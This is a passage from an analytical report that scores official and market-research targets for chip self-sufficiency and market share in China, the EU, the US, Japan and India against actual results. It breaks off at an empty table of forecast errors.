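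The calculation also counts every dollar of chips made in China toward domestic demand, even if the chips are exported. In 2018, China exported $43 billion of memory chips, nearly all from foreign-owned factories. That is two-thirds of the total output figure for 2016.

Finally, China's share of the world chip market has to grow from 53% in 2016 to 70% in 2030. The 53% must already include chips that leave China in exported devices, since Kim and VerWey put the share at about 20% without them. Reaching 70% would require more of the world's electronics assembly to move to China, at a time when rising wages were pushing some of it to Southeast Asia. The chip market outside China would also be no larger in 2030 than in 2016, at about $156 billion.

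The other two assumptions make the self-sufficiency rate look higher, but a larger market makes any given rate harder to reach. In a market that size, fabs in China would have to make $305 billion of chips in 2030, or 57% of the world's total, to meet 80% of demand. Kim and VerWey call this "wildly optimistic".

The output figures probably also contain the double counting found in China's official industry totals. Kim and VerWey think the drafters took the figures from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and Chinese data support this. *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2015 sales for design, manufacturing and packaging that add up to RMB 361 billion, or about $58 billion. One more year of ordinary growth would bring this total to roughly the $65.3 billion in the Green Book.

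### How far off the chip numbers were

Blaugher and Gordon judge that China missed its 2020 chip goal. They put its self-sufficiency at 16.6% that year against a goal of 50%, which is the first edition's 49% rounded up. The goal was therefore 33 points too high, and the 2017 edition's was 41 points too high. A forecast of no change from IC Insights' 2014 rate of 15.1% would have missed by only 1.5 points.

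Most of the 33-point error came from how the committee counted. It put the rate at 41% in 2015, about 26 points above IC Insights' figure for the year before. It then projected a gain of 8 points by 2020, but China gained about 1 on IC Insights' measure, so the projected change was wrong by about 7 points.

By the committee's own accounting, China came close to the goal. Nikkei put the industry's 2020 sales at $137 billion, just short of the 2017 edition's $140 billion and 61% above the first edition's $85.1 billion. Dividing those sales by the 2017 edition's projected market gives 57%, one point below the goal. An official could fairly say that the industry hit its sales goal, but the double counting makes those sales a poor basis for a self-sufficiency rate. Even the Chinese authorities' figure of around 30% falls clearly short of the goal.

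The design industry shows the same pattern. The roadmap has design output rising from $20 billion to $40 billion and then $60 billion. Official design sales of about $89 billion in 2024 were already well above $60 billion, but DIGITIMES' much lower count for 2022 would fall short of even $40 billion.

One line of the Commission's scorecard probably understates how far China fell short. Blaugher and Gordon test a goal of "over 14 percent" of the world market by 2020 and report 11% of global value added in 2022. The 2015 roadmap lists 14.7% as the share for 2015 and 21.3% as the share for 2020. Blaugher and Gordon appear to have used the 2015 figure as the 2020 goal, so the true shortfall was larger.

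China also missed its goals for products other than chips. The next table covers domestic market share in the sectors where Blaugher and Gordon found broad shortfalls.

| Product | Goal | Latest result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 50% by 2020 | 16.6% (2020) | +33 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 50% by 2020 | 16% (Q3 2024) | +34 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% by 2025 | about 33% | +47 |
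| Industrial robots | 70% by 2025 | 52% (Q1–Q3 2024) | +18 |
| Farm machinery | 95% by 2025 | 90% (2023) | +5 |
| Mainline aircraft | 10% by 2025 | 7% (2024) | +3 |

All six goals were too high, by an average of 23 percentage points. The average overstates the plan's bias, because the table leaves out the sectors where China did well and some of the results are from before the deadline. An industry can also do well and still miss its goal. Chinese robot makers nearly tripled their share of the home market, from 18% in 2015, but still fell 18 points short.

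### Chipmaking equipment: 16% or 35%?

Export controls affect equipment more than any other stage of the supply chain, so its localisation rate gets a lot of attention. The 16% that Blaugher and Gordon report for the third quarter of 2024 looks impossible to reconcile with the 35% for 2025 that Van Gerven cited in January 2026, using China Semiconductor Industry Association data, in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

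According to the association, the rate rose by 10 points in 2025, which puts 2024 at 25%. About 10 points of the jump from 16% to 35% are therefore a year's growth on the association's measure, and the other 9 are the gap between the two sources' figures for 2024. Neither figure comes with a full definition. The gap may arise because the association counts machines while the Commission's source measures their value. China still imports most of its lithography machines, which are among the most expensive tools in a fab, so a rate by value would be lower than a rate by number. The two sources could also differ on whether to include foreign-owned fabs.

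China reportedly beat its later goal of 30% by 2025, reaching 35% on the association's series. If the Commission's lower figure for 2024 is right and the rate then rose by the same 10 points as in the association's series, China reached only 26% and missed the goal. The association also represents the industry whose progress it measures.

The Green Book's 50% is a separate goal and narrower than the scorecard suggests. The 2015 roadmap applies it first to equipment for 90–32 nm process nodes and later to equipment for 20–14 nm nodes. The Commission's 16% appears to cover all equipment, so it doesn't directly measure progress in either range. Blaugher and Gordon report that Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6% of domestic demand for the more advanced range in 2023. For the older range, China may have come much closer to 50% than the scorecard implies.

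Progress also varies by type of machine. Van Gerven reports domestic shares above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in metrology (the tools that measure and inspect wafers) and 18% in lithography. The Chinese toolmaker Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. A fab needs every type of machine, so an average of 35% does not mean that China could run 35% of its fabs without foreign suppliers.

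Part of the recent increase is compulsory. Beijing reportedly now approves a chipmaker's expansion only if at least half of the new production equipment comes from domestic suppliers. Under such a rule, the rate will probably keep rising even where the domestic machines are worse, so it becomes a weaker guide to their quality.

### What went well

Blaugher and Gordon conclude that China met most of its targets in about half of the plan's ten sectors, including electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and biopharma and medical devices. Even in chips, they see a large expansion. China's share of world capacity for mature logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, and its mature-node capacity grew more than four times as fast as global demand. In early 2024 SMIC became the world's third-largest foundry, with 6% of global revenue.

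The roadmap's goal for physical capacity also seems to have been within reach. The committee wanted 700,000 12-inch wafers a month by 2020, 1 million by 2025 and 1.5 million by 2030. Wu and colleagues report that mature-process capacity had passed 1 million wafers a month by 2024. They don't give the wafer size, but the figure comes right after a count of 12-inch production lines. Their figure probably includes foreign-owned fabs, since Wei Shaojun put the capacity of Chinese-owned chipmakers at only 440,000 a month a year or two earlier.

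Most of that capacity makes cheap chips, so it did much less to raise the self-sufficiency rate measured in dollars. Wu and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a government research institute, estimate that Chinese logic manufacturing is three generations behind the leaders and ordinary memory (DRAM) is more than five years behind. They conclude that China has not fundamentally reversed its weakness in chips.

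In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) assess broad outcomes, such as dependence on imports and on foreign firms, rather than each Green Book target. Their consultancy, Rhodium Group, wrote the assessment for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies. They found that China reduced its reliance on imports largely by pressing foreign companies to produce locally, and they name memory chips as a success of this approach. This is progress if self-sufficiency is measured by where chips are made, but much less if it is measured by where the chipmakers are headquartered. China remained heavily dependent on foreign firms for cutting-edge chips.

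The two assessments agree more about chips than about the plan as a whole. Rhodium Group's summary rates new-generation information technology, the sector that includes chips, as "mixed" on all four of its measures. It also rates electric vehicles as "mixed" and biomedicine as "weak" or "mixed", but Blaugher and Gordon count both among the successes. "Half of the sectors" therefore reflects one team's judgement about which targets matter most, and a different team could defend a lower number.

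The successes are also weak evidence that setting targets works. Blaugher and Gordon point out that China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015. The targets for those sectors mostly projected existing trends.

### Were these ever predictions?

Defenders of the targets often say they were meant to set a direction, not to forecast. The official texts give this some support. The draft outline in NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) describes itself as a statement of the state's strategic intent and a guide for others' actions, and the government describes the Green Book as non-binding. Investment also followed the plan. By 2024, state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production under its CHIPS Act.

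The reply is convincing for the State Council's 40% and 70% figures, but much weaker for the Green Book's chip rates, because those look like forecasts. The 2015 roadmap lists them under "Requirements", next to market sizes and growth rates, in sentences where output "is expected to reach" a given value. The objectives come afterwards, in a separate list that has no self-sufficiency rate. Blaugher and Gordon call the numbers goals, but acknowledge in a footnote that the Green Book set no explicit localisation target for chips and gave a baseline scenario. The roadmap's drafters had advice from 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts, and they based most of the plan's targets on forecasts of market and technology trends.

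However, the drafters did not behave like forecasters. Blaugher and Gordon think they probably raised some targets to fit political goals such as the 70% requirement. The 2017 revision is consistent with this, since it raised the 2020 rate despite a lower starting point, which a forecaster would not normally do. The chip rates seem to have begun as a projection based on a generous definition and become more of an aspiration in 2017.

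Scoring the targets is still reasonable because people use them as predictions, whatever their drafters intended. The record suggests that an official Chinese target is good evidence of where subsidies and procurement rules will go, but a poor central estimate for a forecast. The size of the likely miss depends on how far Chinese firms have to go. Targets were close to the trend where those firms were already strong, but too high by 30 points or more where a few foreign companies held the key technology, as in chips and machine tools.

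### 80% by 2030

The figure now cited is 80% self-sufficiency by 2030. TrendForce, summarising Nikkei, reports that 13 industry executives proposed it in a five-year roadmap, along with a 7 nm production line that uses only domestic equipment. TrendForce's headline, however, attributes the target to China.

The apparent source is an academic paper, *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), published in February in *Science & Technology Review*, a journal affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology. Its 13 authors include the heads of the memory maker YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean, but seven work at universities, so "13 executives" is wrong. The abstract calls for stronger leading companies, better coordination and more targeted investment, and it does not mention 80%.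 It also lists "imperfect data statistics" among the industry's problems, which could make the goal hard to score.

*Leading executives call for Chinese tech self-sufficiency plan* (Ma, 2026) describes a paper in which executives urge Beijing to pool national resources for design software, EUV lithography and silicon wafers. They ask how China could create its own ASML, with the authority to allocate money and people across institutions. They would have less reason to ask if China already had a national target and a budget to match.

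Beijing does not appear to have adopted the 80% figure. The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2026, calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and for better mature processes, more advanced manufacturing capacity, and domestic equipment and materials. The chip passages that China Electronics News reprinted from it contain no self-sufficiency rate, though the plan does set numerical goals elsewhere, including 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G. In September the industry ministry and the state planning agency issued a more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing. It ranks chips as its first priority and aims for more than RMB 30 trillion in revenue by 2030, with 3.5% of revenue spent on research, according to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Neither that article nor Yicai Global's *China Sets USD4.5 Trillion Revenue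 Goal for Electronic Information Manufacturing by 2030* (2026) reports a chip self-sufficiency rate.

The officials' silence probably has something to do with the US tariffs of 2018. Boullenois and colleagues describe how, after the United States put tariffs on goods from the plan's sectors, the government stopped using the Made in China 2025 name that year but continued the policies. Foreign governments can retaliate against a published rate, and critics can score it. The lack of a rate is weak evidence about the government's effort, and the US Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) describes state intervention as broader than ever. Some Chinese specialists are also moving away from replacement as the main goal. In *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that toolmakers should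 shift from substituting foreign machines to developing new technical routes, which a self-sufficiency rate would measure poorly.

The 2017 Green Book gave the same 80% figure for the same year, though nothing shows that the new proposal took it from there. Like its predecessor, the new target has no clear definition in the public reports. By Nikkei's measure, the rate was 33% in 2024, so China would need to gain 47 points in six years, or almost 8 a year. Goldman Sachs' 14% for the same year would leave 66. But the rate is already about half by the measure of Wei Shaojun, one of the paper's authors, which would leave only 30 points. His measure appears to include chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so those chips could help China reach 80%.

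## Score the official targets of Europe, the United States, Japan and India

China's 33-point miss in 2020 could mean that Chinese planners exaggerate, or that governments everywhere set chip targets they can't reach. Europe is the most useful comparison, because the EU also set a percentage target with a deadline, and its own auditors have checked its progress.

### What Europe's 20% measures

In 2021 the European Commission proposed that by 2030 Europe should make 20%, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips. This became one of the EU's Digital Decade targets and the overall objective of the EU's Chips Act of 2023. The Council of the EU uses the full wording, but most other people shorten it to 20% of the world's chips, which is a different target.

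According to *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), by the European Court of Auditors, the Commission defined "cutting-edge" as below 5 nm and "sustainable" as ten times more energy efficient than chips were in 2021. Only Taiwan and South Korea were making chips even at 5 nm in 2020, so Europe's share of cutting-edge output was zero. The Commission nevertheless gave a starting value of 10%, which was the share of revenue earned by EU-headquartered companies across the whole value chain, including equipment and materials. "Doubling from 10% to 20%" therefore compared two different quantities.

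The value-chain measure counts equipment sales, so Europe's share rises when the Dutch firm ASML sells a lithography machine to a fab in Taiwan. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed second Chips Act, forecasts that the EU's share of equipment revenue will rise from 27.9% in 2023 to 33.5% in 2030. It forecasts that over the same period the EU's share of chip revenue will fall from 10.1% to 9.6%, and its share of foundry revenue from 0.9% to 0.5%.

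An earlier EU strategy, from 2013, aimed to bring the EU's share of world chip production, then about 10%, closer to its share of world GDP within a decade. People often remember this as a 20% target, probably because the EU's share of GDP was around a fifth. The auditors say it would have required doubling the value of European output by 2020–2025. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but the rest of the world grew faster, and the EU's share was about 9% in 2020. Funding was a problem from the start. An industry group estimated that the strategy needed €50–60 billion of public investment, of which EU and national budgets accounted for only €8.9 billion. Most of the rest was supposed to come as loans from the European Investment Bank. The Commission did not fully evaluate why the strategy failed before it wrote the Chips Act.

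### The Commission's own forecasts

The auditors concluded in April 2025 that the EU was "very unlikely" to reach 20% by 2030. Their main evidence was the Commission's own July 2024 forecast of an 11.7% share. That was about 8 points short of the target but above the 9.8% that Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025) gives for 2022.

The projected gain has since disappeared. In June 2026 the Commission published two documents within two weeks of each other, both using data from the research firm IDC. The second was its yearly progress report, *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026).

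| Measure of the EU's share | Starting value | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Value-chain revenue, July 2024 forecast | 9.8% (2022) | 11.7% |
| Value-chain revenue, impact assessment | 11.7% (2023) | 11.6% |
| Value-chain revenue, Digital Decade report | 8.8% (2025) | just under 9% |
| Chip revenue, impact assessment | 10.1% (2023) | 9.6% |
| Chip production capacity, impact assessment | 8.1% (2023) | 8.1% |

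The last value-chain forecast comes from dividing the €143 billion that the Commission expects European firms to earn in 2030 by a world total of more than €1.6 trillion. The other June figure is almost 3 points higher. The gap most likely comes from a later estimate of the world market, which AI chips have pushed up sharply, though the two totals may also cover different industries. Another figure comes from Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, a Brussels news report from the same month, which says the EU produces barely 10.5% of the world's chips.

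The disagreement hardly affects the score, because all the June 2026 forecasts show a flat share, about 8 to 12 points from the target. A straight line from 9.8% in 2022 to the Commission's forecast of 11.7% in 2030 gives 10.5% for 2025. The actual figure was 8.8%. If the 2022 and 2025 figures are comparable, the Commission's forecast missed by 1.7 points on this basis, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 1.0.

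### Why new factories left the share where it was

Europe's share is flat even though its factories are growing. The Commission expects capacity to rise by 30%, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030, while the rest of the world grows just as fast. (One passage of the impact assessment says the EU "has increased" its capacity by 30%, but the same paragraph adds that the new investments haven't yet led to production. The 30% is still a forecast.)

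If Europe's 1.39 million wafers a month is 8.1% of the world total in 2030, factories elsewhere will make about 15.8 million. Europe would then need about 3.9 million a month to reach the 20% target, or 3.7 times its 2023 capacity. This is close to the auditors' estimate that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity.

A similar calculation with investment figures was possible when the Commission presented the Chips Act in February 2022. That month ASML estimated that Europe would have to invest €63 billion to keep a share of 8%, and €251 billion by 2030 to reach 20%. ASML sells machines to new fabs and had a reason to estimate high, but even half of its higher figure would have exceeded the plan, which aimed to mobilise at least €86 billion, including private money. The Commission directly controlled about €4.5 billion of that. A later industry study expected Europe to receive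 €147 billion, or about 7%, of the €2,162 billion that chipmakers would invest worldwide from 2024 to 2032, which makes a 20% share of output unlikely.

The national plans didn't add up to the target either. The member states the auditors visited gave no figure for their own contribution to the 20%, and the Commission had no power to coordinate their subsidies. Chipmakers and national officials told the auditors they saw 20% as an aspiration.

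Timing also made success less likely. A fab takes four to five years to build, so one approved in 2025 may not start production until 2030. The largest factory to come out of the Chips Act, a TSMC joint venture in Dresden, will not be fully operational until 2028. Intel scrapped the most advanced planned factory, a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg that it announced in 2022 and was due to open in 2027. If the target is read literally, Europe's result now depends mostly on Intel's existing site in Ireland, where the Commission expects foundry output to stay modest.

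Officials blame the growth of the market. Chastanet, a Commission official quoted by Science|Business, said that the world market had doubled in a few years and that the first Chips Act had at least maintained Europe's share. This is a fair description but a weak defence of the target, because promising a share of a market also means forecasting its size. The European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing updated in October, puts world chip sales at $796 billion in 2025 and projects $1.51 trillion for 2026. A fifth of the 2026 figure would be about $300 billion, roughly three times what Europe's whole value chain earned in 2025. Most of the growth comes from processors and memory for AI data centres, while Europe mainly makes chips for cars and industry.

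The Commission has not formally dropped its 20% market-share target and still measured Europe against it in its June 2026 progress report. But the general and specific objectives of the second Chips Act, which was still a proposal in October, cover competitiveness, security of supply and crisis preparedness but set no market-share target. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, calls the old goal "far too ambitious" and reports that the new draft puts more weight on creating demand for European chips. China likewise stopped publishing a chip self-sufficiency rate in its national plans, so the next set of targets will be harder to score in both cases.

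### The American 20%

The United States chose the same percentage but for a much narrower market, leading-edge logic chips. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that the country made none of these chips but that government-backed investments should raise its share of world output to about a fifth by 2030, according to TRT World's *US 'anticipates' to become major chip producer by 2030* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce also had more control over the result than the Commission did. It had $39 billion in manufacturing grants to award and said it would give priority to projects that could be running by 2030. Leading-edge firms alone had asked for more than $70 billion, according to Hsiao's DIGITIMES report *US aims for 20% of leading-edge logic chip manufacturing by 2030*.

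Industry projections for US chipmaking as a whole are much more modest. In 2020 BCG and SIA expected the US share of world capacity to fall from 12% to 10% by 2030 without new subsidies. In 2024, after the subsidies had passed, they projected a rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032. They expected the US share of capacity for logic chips below 10 nm to grow far more, from zero to 28% over the same ten years.

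The European auditors report that the United States says it is on track for 30% of "global production" by 2032. A chart in the same audit, based on the BCG and SIA study, puts the country at 13% of world capacity in 2030. The 30% almost certainly refers only to leading-edge chips.

A straight line from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032 reaches 22% in 2030, which would meet Raimondo's target. That estimate is probably too high, because new fabs start late in the period and take time to fill. The projection also dates from May 2024, before the worst of the factory delays, and the 28% depends on so few factories that a delay at any one of them matters.

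- **TSMC Arizona.** In 2020 TSMC announced that its first fab there would start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, but it then reached high-volume production at 4 nm in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC first scheduled the second fab for 2026 and later moved it to 2027 or 2028.
- **Samsung Taylor.** Samsung announced this Texas plant in 2021 for the second half of 2024 and later put it back to 2026.
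- **Intel Ohio.** Intel announced two fabs near Columbus in 2022, with production to begin in 2025. In February 2025 it moved the first one to 2030 or 2031.

Construction problems explain only part of this. TSMC had large customers waiting for its Arizona output, while Intel and Samsung were short of outside customers for their most advanced processes, and Intel was losing money. Intel's troubles removed the most advanced plant from Europe's plan and delayed one of the largest in America's. The auditors had warned that a target that depends on a few very large projects can fail when one company changes its plans.

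The meaning of "leading-edge" also changes over time. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, which were close to the best available in 2024 but will be several generations old by 2030. The United States could meet the target if everything below 10 nm counts, but miss it by a wide margin if only the newest nodes count. A forecaster should decide which nodes count before scoring the target.

### Japan and India

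Japan's main target is for companies that make chips in the country to earn ¥15 trillion from them by 2030. That is about €107 billion at the auditors' exchange rates and three times the 2020 level of about ¥5 trillion. Japan could meet this target even if its share of world chipmaking capacity fell, and the industry study used by the auditors projects a fall from 18% in 2020 to 15% in 2030. The €107 billion would be about 6% of the $1.91 trillion that the industry's statistics body projects for the world market in 2027. Rising chip prices make a target in yen easier to reach, but they make it harder for a country that sells little memory to hold its share of the world market.

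Japan's record on individual factories is short and mixed. In 2021 TSMC announced a fab in Kumamoto that would start production by the end of 2024, and it began mass production on schedule that December. The fab made older kinds of chip than the Arizona plant, and Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, both likely customers, own part of it. TSMC started building a second Kumamoto fab later than planned. Rapidus, a new state-backed company, has a harder task because it aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027, although no company in Japan had made advanced logic chips for more than a decade.

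India's best-known goal was to make its first chip by December 2024. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised this in 2023, the year the American memory maker Micron announced a plant in Sanand, Gujarat. In early 2025 he moved the date to later that year. In August Prime Minister Narendra Modi said Indian-made chips would be on the market by the end of 2025. Vaishnaw presented Modi with the first chips at a trade show in September, about nine months after the original date.

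How late India was depends on what counts as its first chip. The main chip at the September presentation was a processor for space rockets, made at 180 nm in a government laboratory in Mohali that first produced chips in the 1980s. The original promise was based on Micron's plant, which packages and tests memory chips made elsewhere. That plant was still in pilot production at the end of 2025, so by that measure the delay was at least a year. Tata is building India's first large commercial wafer fab in Dholera with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, and the fab's first chip was originally due in December 2026.

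### The 20% that was met

The one famous percentage target that a country reached on time was for foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market. In the mid-1980s American chipmakers complained that Japanese companies were selling memory chips below cost abroad and refusing to buy foreign chips at home. In a confidential side letter to a 1986 agreement, Japan's government acknowledged the US industry's expectation that the foreign share would rise from about 8.5% to slightly more than 20% within five years.

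The foreign share of Japan's semiconductor market was only about 14% when the 1986 US-Japan agreement ran out in 1991, about 6 points short of the expected 20%. A new agreement that year openly stated the expectation that the share would reach 20% by the end of 1992, though it said the figure was not a guarantee. The share was 20.2% in the fourth quarter of 1992.

The measure classified sales by the location of the seller's headquarters. The numerator was sales in Japan by foreign-owned companies, so chips that Texas Instruments made in its Japanese factories counted as foreign, as did memory from South Korea, but chips that Japanese firms made abroad did not. The two governments used different formulas, and Japan's gave a somewhat higher result. Both governments calculated a figure every quarter, which left little room to argue about the outcome.

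Several things pushed the foreign share up at once. Japan's trade ministry pressed the largest electronics companies to buy more foreign chips, and they set up purchasing plans. They had reason to take the pressure seriously because the United States had put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in 1987 over the first agreement. Japan's 1992 recession shrank the chip market against which the share was measured. Personal computers, which used American processors, were also becoming a larger part of demand.

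The timing suggests that the pressure mattered a good deal. The share was 15.9% in the third quarter of 1992 and rose by more than 4 points in the next quarter, the last before the deadline, which looks like companies moving orders forward. It then fell below 20% for the first three quarters of 1993. From 1994 it stayed well above 20%, which is harder to attribute to a single push and probably had more to do with computers.

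### The cases side by side

| Target | Starting value | Result or current projection | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: share of world output near its share of GDP (about 20%), by the early 2020s | 10% (2013) | about 9% (2020) | about 11 points | Never reached |
| EU: 20% of cutting-edge chips by 2030 | 0%, or 10% of value-chain revenue (2020) | just under 9% of value-chain revenue in 2030 | about 11 points | Not yet due |
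| US: 20% of leading-edge logic by 2030 | 0% (2024) | 28% of capacity below 10 nm in 2032 | None projected | Not yet due |
| Japan: ¥15 trillion in chip sales by 2030 | about ¥5 trillion (2020) | Not yet due | – | – |
| Japan: Rapidus 2 nm production in 2027 | None | Not yet due | – | – |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab in 2024 | – | Late 2024 | – | None |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab in 2026 | – | 2027 or 2028 | – | 1–2 years |
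| Samsung Taylor in late 2024 | – | 2026 | – | About 2 years |
| Intel Ohio in 2025 | – | 2030 or 2031 | – | 5–6 years |
| Intel Magdeburg in 2027 | – | Cancelled | Whole plant | – |
| TSMC Kumamoto by the end of 2024 | – | December 2024 | – | None |
| India: first chip by December 2024 | – | September 2025, or 2026 for Micron's plant | – | 9 months to over a year |
| US and Japan: 20% foreign share by 1991 | 8.5% (1986) | about 14% | 6 points | About 17 months |
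| US and Japan: 20% foreign share by the end of 1992 | about 14% (1991) | 20.2% | None | None |

China's misses look less exceptional beside these. Europe missed its first goal by about 11 points and is heading for a similar miss on its second. China missed by 33 points, but most of that gap came from an inflated starting figure. The remaining 7 points are a smaller miss than Europe's.

### Are purchases and factory openings easier targets?

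Purchase targets do look easier to meet, though the evidence is one pair of agreements. Buyers can change suppliers in months without anyone having to build anything, and a government can put pressure on a handful of large buyers. However, the same target failed in 1991 under a weaker arrangement, so this kind of goal depends on how much leverage is behind it. China's reported rule that half the equipment in new production lines must be domestic works in a similar way, and China reportedly beat a recent localisation goal for equipment.

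Factories are more likely to open eventually than on time. Seven of the factory dates in the table have a result or a revised schedule, if India's target is taken to mean Micron's plant. Companies met two of them, missed four and abandoned one. Officials can make a delay look shorter by choosing a generous definition of "first chip". TSMC built both fabs that opened on time, and both had customers lined up. Whether a plant has customers seems to be a better guide to its opening than the announced date.

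Share targets are the hardest to meet, because a country has to outgrow rivals that are also subsidising their factories. The auditors report that Taiwan wants 80% of advanced chips by 2033. Europe and the United States each want 20% by 2030, which brings the total to 120% before counting South Korea, Japan or China. The definitions differ, and Taiwan may count TSMC's American output as its own, which would remove some of the overlap. But under any single definition, these governments can't all succeed.

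The American target is stated as a share, but a few factory openings will decide whether it is met, because the share starts from zero in a market with three serious manufacturers. A forecaster can track those plants one at a time. Europe's goal, in the broad form that people quote, depends on thousands of products and on prices set elsewhere, so another fab in Dresden would barely change Europe's share.

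## Score the market-research projections of China's production and capacity

Market-research firms' forecasts for China have come much closer to actual results than the official targets have. The firms also have less excuse for missing, because they sell predictions, whereas a government can call a missed target an aspiration. The forecast for 2025, made five years earlier, was only about one percentage point off, but it contained two errors of more than 20% that mostly cancelled out.

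### The McClean Report series

The longest comparable set of forecasts comes from the McClean Report, a yearly review of the chip industry that IC Insights used to write and TechInsights now publishes. Its self-sufficiency rate is based on where chips are made and covers only integrated circuits (ICs).

| Date of forecast | Starting rate | Forecast rate | Forecast production | Implied Chinese market |
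|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 11.2% (2012) | 13.1% (2017) | – | almost $150 billion |
| July 2013 | 11.1% (2012) | 14.4% (2017) | $20.0 billion | $139 billion |
| January 2019 | 15.3% (2018) | 20.5% (2023) | $47.0 billion | $229 billion |
| January 2020 | 15.7% (2019) | 20.7% (2024) | $43.0 billion | $208 billion |
| January 2021 | 15.9% (2020) | 19.4% (2025) | $43.2 billion | $223 billion |
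| May 2022 | 16.7% (2021) | 21.2% (2026) | $58.2 billion | $275 billion |

Shen reported the January 2013 forecast, including its market figure, in DIGITIMES, and Electronic Design (2019) reported the January 2019 forecast. The other market figures are forecast production divided by the forecast self-sufficiency rate.

Between 2019 and 2021, IC Insights forecast that China's fabs would make $47 billion of chips in 2023, then revised this to $43 billion in 2024, and then to $43.2 billion in 2025. The amount hardly changed, but the date moved back a year each time. Output in 2025 was only about $33.6 billion.

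IC Insights' *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020) describes major progress towards self-sufficiency within five years as "essentially impossible". Yet it projects that the self-sufficiency rate will rise by a full percentage point a year, after a total rise of only 0.6 points in the previous five years.

Part of the excess may come from plants that companies announced but did not complete. The 2019 forecast counted GlobalFoundries and Foxconn among the foreign companies that would have fabs in China by 2023, and Foxconn had just announced a $9 billion fab there. A year later, neither company was on IC Insights' list of important foreign producers.

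IC Insights was too optimistic about China's fabs but too pessimistic about Chinese companies. Its 2013 report, *Foreign IC Companies to Represent 70% of China's IC Production in 2017*, forecast that the foreign share of production would rise from 58% in 2012 to at least 70% in 2017, but it was 61% in 2019. The forecast left Chinese firms with at most $6 billion of output, or about 4% of the Chinese market. By 2019 they had 6%.

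### Scoring the 2025 forecast

In January 2021, IC Insights forecast that China would produce $43.2 billion of chips in 2025, or 19.4% of its market. In November 2025, TechInsights estimated that production would reach $33.6 billion that year in a market of $183.0 billion. That works out to 18.4%, so the forecast share was 1.0 percentage point too high.

| For 2025 | Forecast in January 2021 | Estimated result | Error |
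|---|---|---|---|
| IC production in China | $43.2 billion | $33.6 billion | +29% |
| Chinese IC market | $223 billion | $183.0 billion | +22% |
| Self-sufficiency rate | 19.4% | 18.4% | +1.0 point |
| World IC market | $577.9 billion | about $716 billion | −19% |
| China-based share of world IC market | 7.5% | about 4.7% | +2.8 points |

IC Insights' forecast was 29% too high for production and 22% too high for the market. These errors largely cancel when production is divided by the market (1.29 ÷ 1.22 is about 1.06), so the forecast self-sufficiency rate was 19.4%, against an actual rate of 18.4%. If IC Insights had got the market right and made the same error on production, its rate would have been 23.6%, more than 5 points too high.

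The cancellation was partly luck, but some cancellation should happen every time, because a slump in electronics or chip prices reduces both sales by fabs in China and spending by Chinese buyers. In 2019, production in China fell 18% and the market fell 20%, so the self-sufficiency rate barely moved. This makes the rate easier to forecast than either dollar amount, so a good score on the rate is weak evidence that a firm can forecast China's chip output.

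The result is also imprecise because TechInsights made its estimate before the year was over. A 5% upward revision to production alone would raise the rate to 19.3% and remove nearly all of the error.

The last two rows of the table matter more for judging China's place in the world industry. The $716 billion is approximate, calculated as 90% of the $796 billion of chip sales that the European Parliament's briefing gives for 2025, because ICs make up about nine-tenths of chip sales. IC Insights expected China to buy 39% of the world's ICs in 2025, but China bought about a quarter. According to TechInsights, China's share peaked at 34% in 2020, so the forecast extended a rise that was just ending. Demand grew fastest elsewhere, and Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* reports that the United States has overtaken China as the region with the largest chip demand.

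As a result, fabs in China increased their share of the Chinese market, but their share of world production fell. They made 5.7% of the world's ICs by value in 2020 and about 4.7% in 2025, compared with the 7.5% that IC Insights had forecast for 2025.

### Did the forecasts beat a simple rule?

IC Insights' forecast for 2025 was off by 1.0 point. A forecast of no change from 2020 would have given 15.9%, which is 2.5 points too low. The official 70% goal that people applied to chips was 52 points too high, so a reader in 2021 was much better off with the market-research figure.

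No-change does better against the forecast of world share. It misses by 1.0 point, while IC Insights missed by 2.8.

The forecasts for 2023 and 2024 are harder to score because scoring them requires actual figures based on the same definition. A straight line between 16.7% in 2021 and 18.4% in 2025 gives roughly 17.5% for 2023 and 18.0% for 2024. The table also includes a baseline that assumes the rate will rise as much over the next five years as it did over the previous five. Readers could have calculated this baseline at the time, because IC Insights printed an earlier value in each release. For the 2025 forecast, the earlier value was ten years old (10.2% in 2010), so the baseline uses half of the ten-year gain.

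| Year | Estimated result | IC Insights | Error | No change | Error | Past trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
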